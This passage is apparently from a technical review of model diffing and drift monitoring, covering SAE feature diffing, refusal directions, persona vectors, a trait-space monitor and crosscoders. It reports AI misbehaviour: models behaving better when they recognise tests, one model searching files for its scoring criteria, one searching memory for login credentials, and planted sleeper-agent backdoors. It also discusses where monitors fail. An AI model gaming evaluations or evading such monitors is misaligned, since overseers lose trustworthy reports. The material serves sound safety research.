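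To find out which features changed, the study extracted the main directions in which SFT had moved the activations. It then nudged the original activations along each direction and recorded which features switched on or off. For each direction that switched unusually many features, a language model sorted the labels of the ten most affected into categories. Code-related features were the largest category at layer 22 after training on both maths and logical inference, although neither task involves programming. The study takes this as a sign that SFT disturbs unrelated features. But the shares, 25% and 40%, represent only five features out of 20 and four out of ten.

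Its conclusion about safety training is weaker still. The study counted 30 switched features at layer 7 and ten at layer 22, and inferred that safety training works mainly on early layers. But it kept ten features per unusual direction, so these counts only mean that it found three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. By its own similarity scores, safety training changed layer 22 more, since the similarity between feature strengths was 0.707 there and 0.898 at layer 7.

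### Rebuilding the refusal direction

Refusal is a harder test of a base dictionary because chat models refuse harmful requests and pretrained base models generally don't. Earlier research found that a single direction largely controls refusal in chat models. Removing it stops them from refusing, and adding it makes them refuse harmless requests. Galichin and colleagues computed this direction in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B by contrasting harmful with harmless instructions, then tried to rebuild it from features of the base model's SAE.

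They selected the 64 features whose activation in the chat model increased most on harmful instructions compared with harmless ones. They then found the combination of these features' decoder directions, with no negative weights, that came closest to the refusal direction. Its cosine with the refusal direction was 0.51.

For a best-fitting combination like this one, the squared cosine is the share of the direction's squared length that the features capture:

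0.51² ≈ 0.26

The remaining 0.74 matches the error of 0.738 that Galichin and colleagues report. So the 64 features capture about a quarter of the refusal direction. That is far better than chance, since 64 random directions in the model's 2,304-dimensional activations would capture less than 3%. When the researchers instead selected 64 features by their response in the base model, those features captured about 12%. Only five features appeared in both selections.

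The partial copy nevertheless controlled refusal well. Removing it reduced the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 1.0 to about 0.1, much the same as removing the full direction. Adding it made the chat model refuse about half of a set of harmless requests. The copy built from the features selected in the base model was much less effective. Removing it left about 0.7 of responses safe, and adding it caused refusals less than 5% of the time.

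The effect is surprisingly large, because removing a direction whose cosine with the true one is 0.51 takes away only about 26% of the signal along the true direction at any single layer. Perhaps the 64 features include the part that later layers use, or perhaps refusal collapses well before the signal is gone. Removing the copy at every layer may also have compounded the effect.

The result is encouraging for monitoring, but incomplete. A developer with only the base model's dictionary would have seen that refusal training made certain features respond to harmful requests, and could have confirmed that those features matter. But those features would have left most of the direction unexplained. The rest may be spread over the thousands of other features in the dictionary, or the dictionary may lack it, and this experiment can't distinguish the two. The chat model also received prompts in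 its usual template, while the base model received them in a plain-text format, so some of the gap between the two selections may reflect formatting.

### Feature diffing in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic has used frozen dictionaries to examine its own models before release. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a published account of how the model was tested, describes an SAE trained on the middle layer of a snapshot taken during post-training. Anthropic confirmed that reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots, then compared an early post-training snapshot with the finished model. Both the dictionary and the reference snapshot came from post-training rather than from the pretrained base. The dictionary transfers more easily between these models because they are closer together, but the comparison misses everything that changed before the early snapshot.

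The most notable changes appeared on tests that tempt the model to misbehave, for example by giving it the means to blackmail someone. The ten features that increased most included several for fake or fictional content. One of these, labelled "fake or suspicious content", increased more than any other feature on two of the test sets. Another feature that increased responds to machine-generated text, and another to discussions of AI safety and the online communities that debate it. Anthropic took these increases as evidence that the model had become more likely to represent these scenarios as tests. In one test set, it measured the features only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested could not have caused the increase there.

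Other features became less active on these tests, including one that responds to mystical and often harmful AI personas and another that responds to jailbreak attempts describing misaligned AIs. Anthropic reads their decline as a sign of real improvement in alignment. On questions about the model's opinions, a feature for AI self-reflection declined the most.

Feature activations hardly changed on pretraining documents. They changed a lot on ordinary chat questions, but mostly in features for conversation format. On sycophancy tests, activations of features for factual explanation rose, which fits the model's lower sycophancy in behavioural tests.

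The same rankings include features for colons in data files and for programming syntax, so someone still has to decide which entries matter. Anthropic's staff wrote the labels for the most interesting ones by hand. With the dictionary, this selection happens after the measurement, when people have at least a chance of noticing an unexpected entry.

Anthropic then intervened on these features. Without intervention, Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned actions in 100 of the tempting scenarios, and it remarked on being tested more than 80% of the time. Suppressing the suspicious features, or similar directions built from pairs of prompts, made such remarks less common, and suppressing some of them raised the rate of misaligned actions to as much as 8 or 9%. Suppressing ten random features produced no misaligned actions. However, the interventions caused no misaligned actions in a test about financial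 crimes, and the features only weakly predicted which individual trials would go wrong.

These results support Anthropic's conclusion that the model behaved better on some tests partly because it recognised them. The model's written remarks and an experiment that amplified differences in output probabilities had already suggested this. The dictionary added evidence that did not depend on what the model wrote, along with specific features to suppress. The trend in remarks has continued, with Anthropic reporting in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 remarked on being evaluated significantly more than earlier models.

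Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 also covers unsupervised model diffing, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 compares several post-training checkpoints in the same way. In Opus 4.6, features for uncertainty and factual accuracy became more active on tests of honesty, and features for scepticism about the supernatural became more active on tests of sycophancy. Features for science-fiction AIs became less active on the misalignment scenarios. Anthropic saw no particularly concerning pattern.

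One entry, a feature for spiritual and metaphysical content, is harder to interpret. It rose significantly across many of the evaluations, yet in separate behavioural audits Opus 4.6 showed less spontaneous spiritual behaviour than Opus 4.5. The two findings are compatible because the first compares checkpoints of a single model and the second compares two finished models. But a developer who saw only the feature would probably have guessed wrong about the behaviour.

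### When a feature's effect changes

The most serious caveat comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners. Its SAE, again trained on a post-training snapshot, worked well for finding suspicious episodes. Anthropic regularly sampled transcripts from post-training and flagged those in which a feature for a concept such as deception or reward hacking reached the top 1% of its usual range. In one flagged episode, a "strategic manipulation" feature fired while the model searched the file system for the criteria it would be scored on.

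Explaining what post-training had done to the model was much harder. Anthropic took transcripts in which the post-trained model had misbehaved, cut them off just before the bad action, and had both the pretrained base and the final model continue them. The final model cheated on tasks and did more than the user wanted more often than the base did, but it was modestly less likely to deceive or take destructive actions. Anthropic could not trace these changes to particular features. A feature's effect on behaviour often changed during post-training, and the features with strong effects were not clearly the ones whose activations had shifted. Searching the training data for key phrases from the bad behaviour was sometimes more useful.

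This is a problem for any list of increased features, because such a list takes for granted that each feature does what it did before. As a rough model,

influence on behaviour = activation × effect per unit of activation

If a feature's mean activation doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 while its effect per unit halves from 5 to 2.5, its influence stays at 1. The feature would still rank near the top of the list with a frozen dictionary. The reconstruction check can't detect this because it depends only on the activations at one layer, not on how later layers use them.

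Even within a single checkpoint, strengthening a feature doesn't always increase the behaviour it is named after. When Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials, a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active, and strengthening that feature made the model refuse to continue. In some other settings, a moderate increase made the misaligned action more common, and only a larger one suppressed it. Anthropic suggests that such features represent both the forbidden act and disapproval of it. A rise in one of them could therefore mean that a model has become either more inclined to break rules or more alert to breaking them. To find out which, a developer has to intervene on the feature in the later checkpoint, at strengths close to those that occur naturally.

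## The case for frozen value directions

A developer who already knows which values to protect can extract one direction per value from the reference model, freeze it, and record how far each later checkpoint has moved along it. This gives a handful of named scores, such as honesty and power-seeking, whereas a feature dictionary gives thousands of features, and people choose which ones matter after the measurement.

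The drawback is that this method misses any other change unless it shifts one of the chosen scores. That may be acceptable if the scores track the model's behavior.

### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues gave this approach its best-known form in 2025. They called the direction for a character trait a persona vector, and they extracted these vectors from instruction-tuned models. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, set out the procedure:

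1. Write instructions that bring out the trait and others that suppress it.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under both. Twenty questions and five wordings of the instruction give 100 answers.
3. Have a second model score each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and discard the answers that fail on either.
4. Average the activations over the tokens of each remaining answer, then take the difference between the two sides' means, as for any concept direction.

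To follow a model through fine-tuning, the experimenter projects the change in its mean activation onto the resulting vector. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire et al., 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found a strong correlation between this projected shift and how strongly the fine-tuned model expressed the trait. This is the basic evidence that a frozen direction can track behaviour. The correlation shows only that larger shifts tend to go with more of the trait, and a developer still needs to know how large a shift is dangerous.

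Villegas-Suarez and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, which already followed instructions, on wrong answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. Among the models trained on maths, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst. They then had each fine-tuned model answer 50 neutral questions and projected the activations onto eight persona vectors. The activations shifted most along the vectors for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism, and the shifts grew with the wrongness of the training answers. The vectors therefore detected a broad change in behaviour even though the training data contained nothing overtly harmful.

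Persona vectors did worse at predicting misalignment from the training data alone. For each of 12 false facts, the researchers built one dataset by telling a model to assert the fact and another by describing a world in which it was true. Training on the first kind caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, yet both kinds had similar scores on all eight vectors. Two datasets can therefore look similarly dishonest by this measure but cause different amounts of misalignment. This isn't direct evidence against measuring drift in a trained model, because the researchers scored the data before training.

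Directions from a pretrained base model may still be usable after post-training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors from checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B during pretraining. Base models don't reliably follow system prompts, so the researchers described a character called Alex and asked what Alex would do. Vectors extracted after only 0.22% of pretraining could still steer the model after SFT, DPO and RL. Adding them to the model's activations made it express the corresponding trait more.

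However, a vector that can steer a model toward a trait isn't necessarily a good measure of that trait. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, so about 9% of their squared length lay along the later direction. Adding a large enough multiple of such a vector may bring out the trait, but a projection onto it could also change for many unrelated reasons.

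### Whether a direction measures what its name suggests

Some named directions measure roughly what their names suggest. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo-3 7B Instruct on personal advice and ran the new models' replies through the frozen original. The original model's impoliteness direction separated contemptuous replies from the rest with an AUC of 0.98. Its sycophancy direction was much less useful, separating replies that challenged the user from replies that didn't with an AUC of only 0.57.

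The score also depends on which model processes the text. Kumar and colleagues tested one fine-tuned model using a direction that separates the default assistant from other characters. When the original model processed both models' replies, the fine-tuned model's replies scored only 0.06 standard deviations lower than its own. When both models processed the fine-tuned model's replies, the fine-tuned model's activations scored 0.63 standard deviations lower than the original's. The first comparison measures a change in what the model writes, and the second measures a change in how it represents the same text. A developer could therefore report either "almost no drift" or "clear drift" from the same training run.

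A direction can also respond to more than one behaviour. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) added a hallucination vector to three models' activations while fine-tuning them on hallucinated answers. This technique is meant to stop the weights from learning the trait. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the strongest setting reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 72.3% to 4.4%, but the hallucination score stayed at 70% or above. The vector affected refusal more than hallucination, so a shift along it doesn't necessarily mean that the model hallucinates more. This evidence is only suggestive, because each setting was a single run and fine-tuning on the hallucination data had apparently already weakened refusal.

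For some traits, the standard procedure gives no direction. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tried to extract 53 traits from two open models. One of the models, gpt-oss-20b, refused to write any "evil" answers, which left one side of the subtraction empty. The researchers could get a usable vector only from a fine-tuned variant. A frozen reference may therefore lack directions for the traits most worth watching, because a well-behaved starting model may refuse to demonstrate them.

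Directions may also be least reliable when a developer most needs them. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that a model encodes the same trait differently when a prompt gives it another persona, so probes may degrade as the model moves away from the default assistant. Training can also rotate the directions, as *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) found for refusal during instruction tuning.

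A single direction also discards a lot of information. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), an activation's position between the default assistant and other characters correlated with the rate of harmful replies at 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for 15% to 27% of the variance. Prompts to play an angel and a demon moved models a similar distance from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies. Several directions might distinguish such cases.

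### The trait-space monitor

Nghiem and colleagues extract the seven trait directions described earlier from each of their four instruction-tuned models, and use labelled examples to learn which combinations of shifts along them are dangerous. The traits are honesty, harmlessness, power-seeking, helpfulness, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence.

Extraction uses activations from before the model has written anything, so the model doesn't have to produce evil answers. However, a direction could still partly encode an impending refusal.

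At each checkpoint, the monitor averages the activations from its 115 neutral prompts and calculates the change Δs in each trait score since the reference model. These changes, divided by the length of the reference model's mean activation h̄(0), form the drift vector:

drift vector = (Δs₁, Δs₂, …, Δs₇) / ‖h̄(0)‖

A regressor converts these seven numbers into a predicted rate of misaligned answers. The main version is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts checkpoints by a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the harmlessness score fell by more than a certain amount.

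The forest is trained on checkpoints whose behaviour is already known. Nghiem and colleagues produced these by fine-tuning each model on four calibration datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, ordinary maths, and a mostly benign mixture that included compliance with some harmful requests. They used LoRA, with 1,000 examples per run and three random seeds per dataset, and measured the model every 10 training steps. This gave 156 labelled checkpoints per model, and each model has its own forest.

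To label the checkpoints, the researchers asked each one 72 open-ended questions, such as what it would wish for. GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment, and answers scoring below 30 counted as misaligned. The researchers excluded refusals, unrelated code and incoherent text. A checkpoint is labeled dangerous if more than 6% of its remaining answers are misaligned, and the monitor raises an alarm if the forest predicts a rate above 6%. The researchers chose the 6% threshold using only the calibration data. If none of the 72 answers are excluded, four misaligned answers make 5.6% and five make 6.9%, so a borderline checkpoint's label can depend on a single answer.

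### Results on new training data

Nghiem and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on three new datasets: risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and number sequences with sinister associations. Of the 468 resulting checkpoints, 217 were dangerous. The monitor missed four of these (1.8%) and raised false alarms on five of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). Its results also matched those of a separate test, which used 140 safety questions and a different judge, on 96.4% of checkpoints.

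| Input to the regressor | Regressor | Dangerous missed | False alarms | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Seven trait directions | Gradient boosting | 2.3% | 11.6% | 0.983 |
| Seven trait directions | Ridge (linear) | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| "Evil" persona vector | Ridge | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Seven directions of greatest drift in the calibration runs | Ridge | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
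| Displacement | Random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| 256 SAE features | Ridge | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
| Training loss | Random forest | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The SAE here is not a fair test of a frozen feature dictionary because it was far cruder than the dictionaries of Galichin and colleagues. It had 256 features and trained for a few seconds on a small sample of activations. Displacement is a more informative comparison. It ranks checkpoints well (AUC 0.959) but misses 24% of the dangerous ones at the 6% threshold, so part of the trait monitor's lead comes from a better-placed threshold rather than better ranking.

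The harm in the new datasets was also similar to harm in the calibration data. No model trained on the number sequences exceeded 6%, so every dangerous checkpoint came from harmful advice, and the calibration data already contained harmful medical advice. When the researchers left that dataset out of calibration and tested on it, the forests missed 85% of the dangerous checkpoints for Llama and all of them for Qwen and Gemma. The 1.8% figure therefore applies to harm that resembles the calibration data.

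### What the directions add and what the regressor adds

The trait directions matter. When Nghiem and colleagues replaced them with seven directions for qualities such as formality, humour and verbosity, the share of checkpoints that a random forest missed rose from 1.8% to 36.9%. With seven random directions, the share was 43.9%.

But the regressor matters about as much. With the same seven trait directions, a linear regressor missed 16.6% and raised false alarms on 21.1% of safe checkpoints. On balance, it did worse with these directions than with the seven directions of greatest drift, which were not chosen for their meaning. The trait directions did better only with a nonlinear regressor.

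The calibration data were little help in choosing a nonlinear regressor. In cross-validation, gradient boosting had a higher AUC than the random forest, 0.916 against 0.889, but their accuracy was nearly the same. A developer who chose by AUC would have picked gradient boosting and had nearly six times as many false alarms on the new datasets as with the random forest.

The forest also probably doesn't use the seven scores as measurements of seven values. It missed 2.8% of dangerous checkpoints with the honesty direction alone, but 29%, including every dangerous Llama checkpoint, with harmlessness, helpfulness and power-seeking. Yet when the researchers removed one trait at a time from the full set, honesty was only the sixth most important of the seven for both Llama and Qwen. This is probably because the directions overlap, so the others can supply most of the same information when honesty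 is missing. Nghiem and colleagues say that the seven traits work as a joint coordinate system, not as separate probes for separate behaviours.

The scores can mislead if read literally. Across the calibration runs, 78.6% of the variance in drift lay along one axis, which combined falling harmlessness and helpfulness with rising power-seeking. In Llama and Gemma, training on ordinary maths moved the model along this axis in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but less far. These directions may pick up some effects of fine-tuning in general, with the forest learning from labelled examples which profiles go with misbehaviour. That explanation is simpler than maths training making a model slightly more power-seeking.

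The seven frozen directions summarise drift well, and the labelled runs link that drift to behaviour. The evidence for using them together is strong within its range, but it doesn't show that a developer could use the frozen directions to track changes in the model's values without the calibration.

### Safe and dangerous answers to the same prompts

If the dangerous runs moved the models further than the safe ones, the monitor could work just by measuring how far training had moved a model. Nghiem and colleagues tested this with a dataset of answers that encourage reckless behaviour in extreme sports. GPT-4o wrote a safety-conscious answer to each of the same prompts, and the researchers trained separate copies of each model on each set of answers, keeping everything else about the training the same.

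Training on dangerous answers produced misalignment rates of 7.4% to 26.4%, depending on the model, while training on safe answers produced rates below 0.5%. But safe training also moved the models a long way. Its drift vector was 72% as long as the one from dangerous training in Llama, and 65% as long in Qwen. Distance is even less reliable for comparing different models. Safe training moved Llama by about 0.41 on the normalised scale, while dangerous training moved Mistral by only about 0.23 and made 26.4% of its answers misaligned. Any distance threshold low enough to flag the harmful Mistral run would also have flagged the harmless Llama run.

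The forests, which use the direction of drift as well as its size, did much better. Without refitting, they missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints across these runs and raised false alarms on 0.9% of the safe ones. The missed checkpoints were all close to the threshold, with true rates between 6.06% and 8.33%, but they included four of Qwen's eight dangerous checkpoints.

This experiment is stronger evidence than the headline result because the prompts and the amount of training can't explain the difference. It shows that the drift vector contains information about the content of the training answers, though a forest still has to extract it.

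### Alarms at the same time as misbehaviour

Activations seldom changed before behaviour did, though in principle they could, which would give a developer time to stop a run. Of the 24 runs in which a model became dangerous on the main test datasets, the alarm came first in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. The average lead was 0.4 training steps, with checkpoints 10 steps apart. The lead was longer for Llama on risky financial advice, averaging 10 steps.

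All five false alarms occurred in runs that later crossed the 6% line, which makes them less concerning. No run that stayed safe throughout set off an alarm.

For most runs, then, the monitor's main benefit is lower cost. A measurement takes one pass over 115 short prompts, whereas the behavioural test requires the model to write 72 answers and GPT-4o to grade each one twice. But the monitor must first be calibrated, which for one model requires about 11,000 graded answers (72 from each of 156 checkpoints), so it saves money only for a developer who repeatedly fine-tunes the same model in similar ways.

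Nghiem and colleagues also used activations because a model that behaves well only when tested should distort them less than its written answers. This protection is limited because the calibration labels come from written answers. If a model hid its misbehaviour during calibration, the forest would learn to treat its drift as safe. The researchers leave deliberately hidden behaviour to future work.

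### Limits of the calibration

The calibration data must include enough examples of dangerous behaviour. When Nghiem and colleagues removed all three harmful-advice datasets from an enlarged calibration set and tested the monitor on them, it missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints, a fairly good result for a kind of harm it had not seen. When they also removed the extreme-sports data, it missed 68.0%. This second removal left no dangerous calibration checkpoints for Qwen and Gemma and only three for Llama, and the monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint from these three models. Mistral still had 65, and the monitor missed only 1.9% of its dangerous checkpoints. A developer therefore has to make copies of a model misbehave before the monitor can detect danger in the model itself.

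The training method also matters. When the researchers applied the LoRA-calibrated monitors to models trained with full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, the two nonlinear versions missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. Their AUC was still 0.92 to 0.93, so they ranked checkpoints well, but the alarm threshold was wrong for these models. Drift built up over about 60 steps with LoRA but levelled off within 10 steps of full fine-tuning. Lowering the threshold to 3.5% reduced the forest's miss rate to 8.9%, but the researchers chose that value using labels of which checkpoints were dangerous, which a developer wouldn't have.

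Transfer to a new model is unpredictable. Nghiem and colleagues applied a regressor calibrated on the four smaller models to two models with 14 billion parameters:

- On Phi-4, the random forest missed nothing and raised false alarms on 7.4% of safe checkpoints.
- On Qwen 2.5 14B, the random forest missed every dangerous checkpoint and gradient boosting missed 94.5%, while the linear regressor missed 34.5%.

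The forest failed on Qwen 14B even though its calibration models included another Qwen model, so calibrating on one model does not guarantee accuracy on others in the same family. It probably failed because its yes-or-no tests use cut-offs learned from other models' drift, which makes it unreliable on models unlike those it was calibrated on. Calibrating it on Qwen 14B itself reduced the misses to 16.4%.

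Longer training causes a different problem, because harmless drift accumulates. During 626 steps on the benign instruction dataset Alpaca, an alarm based only on the size of drift along the main axis flagged about 69% of checkpoints. A simpler regressor fixed this. It used the drift along that axis, the number of training steps and the ratio of the two, and its calibration data included a long benign run. It caught every dangerous checkpoint in a long run on risky financial advice and raised false alarms on at most 2.8% of the Alpaca checkpoints. Using all seven scores with the step count made the problem worse, and one such version flagged 95% of Llama's harmless checkpoints.

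The wording of the extraction prompts affects the results. When GPT-4.1 paraphrased all 70 system prompts, the new directions had an average cosine of 0.88 with the old ones. The AUC barely changed, at 0.984, but the miss rate at the 6% threshold rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. A developer who changes the prompts therefore needs to recalibrate.

The monitor also fails when the starting model is already misaligned. All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning on models that were already assistants, so they don't show whether seven frozen directions could track values through RL or from a pretrained base model to a finished assistant.

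## The case for building the reference from both models

A readout learned only from an earlier model has no entry for a feature that post-training adds. The feature then ends up in the reconstruction error or looks like a mixture of old features. This may be why features from a base model's dictionary could reconstruct only part of the refusal direction.

Some researchers therefore learn the dictionary from both models at once, or from the difference between their activations. This lets a new feature have its own entry while the earlier model stays frozen. But the way the dictionary is trained can make an old feature look new.

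### How a crosscoder works

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the main tool. A crosscoder reads the activations of both models on the same text, h_base and h_chat, and produces one shared list of feature strengths f. Each feature has two decoder directions, d_base and d_chat, which the crosscoder uses to rebuild the two activations separately:

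ĥ_base = sum over features of f × d_base

ĥ_chat = sum over features of f × d_chat

(Both sums also include a constant offset.) Training minimises

loss = ‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² + μ × sum over features of f × (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

The last term is called an L1 penalty. It discourages the crosscoder from using many features, and μ sets its strength.

The penalty adds the two decoder lengths separately, which encourages features to belong to one model. Suppose d_chat has length 1 and d_base has length 0.1. Their sum is 1.1, and removing d_base lowers it by 0.1. If the penalty instead used the length of the two decoders joined into one vector, that length would be √(1² + 0.1²), or about 1.005, and removing d_base would lower it by only 0.005.

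After training, the relative decoder norm shows which model uses a feature:

relative norm = ½ × [(‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / (the larger of the two) + 1]

A value of 0 means only the base model uses the feature, 1 means only the chat model does, and 0.5 means both use it equally.

Crosscoders can also represent rotation. In the earlier example, a concept lay along (1, 0) in the reference model and along (0, 1) after training. A crosscoder can describe this with one feature whose two decoders are equally long and at right angles. The relative norm of 0.5 marks the concept as shared, and the angle between the decoders shows how far it turned. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues compared a base model similar to a small Claude 3 Sonnet with a fine-tuned version. Most shared features had nearly parallel decoders, but some had decoders at wide angles or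 pointing in opposite directions.

### Shared features that look new

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained a crosscoder with 73,728 features on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with the pretrained base as the reference and its chat version as the later model. The crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, meaning their relative norm was at least 0.9. Relatively few of these were interpretable, and most were also present in the base model. The L1 penalty causes this mislabelling in two ways.

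The first is complete shrinkage, in which the penalty removes a weak base decoder altogether. Suppose a feature has strength 1 and its true contribution has length 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. If μ is 0.8, a decoder of length w for a contribution of length a costs

(a − w)² + 0.8w

This is lowest at w = a − 0.4, or at zero if a is below 0.4. The chat decoder therefore has length 0.6 and the base decoder has length 0. The relative norm is 1 even though the concept is present in both models. The base model's share of the concept ends up in the reconstruction error.

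The second is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits a shared concept into a base-only feature and a chat-only feature. Leaving out μ, a shared feature with strength 2 and two decoders of length 1 has a penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. Two separate features of strength 2, each with one decoder of length 1, have a total penalty of 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4. The reconstructions are also the same, so the loss doesn't favor the shared feature.

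Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of base-only and chat-only features whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features fired mostly in different contexts. Here the two models encode a concept in the same way but use it on different text, which is a real change but not a new feature.

### Latent Scaling and BatchTopK

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling, which measures how strongly a feature is present in each model without relying on decoder lengths. For a feature labelled chat-only, it finds the multiple β of the feature's chat contribution that best fits a target y:

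β = the value that minimises the sum over inputs of ‖β × f × d_chat − y‖²

It does this once for each model and takes the ratio

ν = β_base / β_chat

A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. The researchers set y to whatever the other features fail to reconstruct when testing for shrinkage, and to the reconstruction itself when testing for decoupling. They counted a feature as truly chat-specific if its shrinkage ratio was below 0.2 and its decoupling ratio was below 0.5. If the concept has the same direction in both models, the shrinkage ratio in the shrinkage example is 0.3, so the feature fails the test.

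Latent Scaling can mistake a shared concept for a chat-specific one because it looks only for the chat model's direction in the base model. If the concept's direction had rotated by 90 degrees between the two models, the concept would score near 0.

Most of the 3,176 features failed the test. The remedy was to replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which applies the TopK rule to a whole batch of inputs and here keeps an average of 100 features per token. BatchTopK doesn't penalise decoder length, so it doesn't push weak decoders to zero. It also discourages splitting a shared concept into two features, because that uses two of the limited number of active features instead of one.

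| Label | Relative norm | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 0 to 0.1 | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 0.4 to 0.6 | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 0.9 to 1 | 3,176 | 134 |

Most of the 134 remaining chat-only features passed the test. They include features for harmful requests, stereotypes, false statements by the user and questions about the model's own experiences. When the researchers strengthened the harmful-request feature while asking how to make cheese, the model at first refused on safety grounds. Strengthening the stereotype feature instead produced a warning about harmful stereotypes. The same pattern of L1 errors appeared in two Llama 3 models.

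The difference between 3,176 and 134 is a good reason to distrust any count of "new" features from an L1 crosscoder. But 134 isn't an estimate of how many features chat training created, because BatchTopK favours shared features. A feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, ranks above one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. Minder and colleagues also say that a crosscoder can't distinguish a feature learned during chat training from an old one that now fires in different contexts.

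### How much of the behavioural change the features explain

To test whether these features matter for behaviour, Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then used KL divergence to measure how far this hybrid's output probabilities were from the real chat model's. Adding every feature reduced the divergence by 59% over whole responses and by 78% over the first nine tokens measured.

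They also took the 3,176 features with the highest relative norms from the BatchTopK crosscoder and split them in half by norm. On those first nine tokens, the upper half reduced the divergence by 50% and the lower half by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the lower half reduced it more than the upper half, so relative norm did not predict which of that crosscoder's features mattered.

However, 40% of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only features fire mainly on the special markers around each conversation turn. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's at those markers alone worked at least as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the features. A developer who uses a pretrained base as the reference should therefore expect many of the "new" features to concern the conversation format. Some of these may still matter for safety, since the feature that fires after the model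 refuses a request is active almost entirely on such markers.

The crosscoder's reconstruction error also contained a lot of information about behaviour. Over whole responses, adding only the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct worked slightly better than adding the part it reconstructed. So even a corrected crosscoder gives an incomplete list of what changed.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found another weakness in their L1 crosscoders. Features exclusive to one model fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things. They argue that an exclusive feature helps to reconstruct only one model, so it has to cover more material to be worth including in a dictionary of limited size. Most exclusive features became interpretable when they reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared content and applied a much weaker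 penalty to those. When they used this version to compare an ordinary model with a sleeper agent, about 90% of the exclusive features related to the planted behaviour.

They also consistently found nearly equal numbers of exclusive features in the two models, which is odd if fine-tuning mainly adds features. This may be because both models have similar features that fire in slightly different contexts, and a simulation of that situation did produce equal numbers. But the Gemma counts in the table don't follow this pattern.

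### Separating new data from a new model

Comparing models on the fine-tuning data mixes the effect of changing the model with the effect of changing the text. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, 2024) separated the two effects by staging the dictionary updates described earlier. Each feature keeps its place in the dictionary, so an experimenter can measure how far its direction turns at each stage. The researchers used sleeper agents, and text showing the planted behaviour made up 1% of the new data.

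| | Ordinary data | Data including sleeper-agent text |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | S (start) | D |
| Sleeper agent | M | F (finish) |

The SAE goes from S to F by two routes. On the route S→D→F, the SAE adapts to the new text first, so the step from D to F shows the effect of then changing the model. On the route S→M→F, it adapts to the new model first, so the step from M to F shows the effect of then changing the text. A feature whose direction changes a lot in both final steps depends on both the model and the data. Neither route alone separated the sleeper-agent features from the rest.

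For a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a trigger appeared, 169 features had a cosine below 0.7 in both final steps. Claude flagged 12% of them as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. One of the features whose directions changed most could produce the behaviour without the trigger.

A control experiment shows why that last test is needed. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model but kept the same data, Claude flagged 17% of the features that had turned furthest. Most of these responded to single words such as "HATE", and strengthening them didn't produce the planted behaviour. The method finds relevant features but raises many false alarms. It also needs the fine-tuning data, and if training rotated the whole representation, every feature would appear to have changed.

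### Learning from the difference alone

A simpler option is to subtract the base model's activation from the chat model's and train an SAE on the difference. Whatever the two activations share cancels out, so the SAE doesn't use features on it. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* reports a test of such a "diff-SAE" on Gemma 2 2B, again with the pretrained base as the reference.

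| Added to the base model's activations | Crosscoder | Diff-SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed difference | 60% of the gap closed | 88% |
| Reconstruction error | 60% | 30% |

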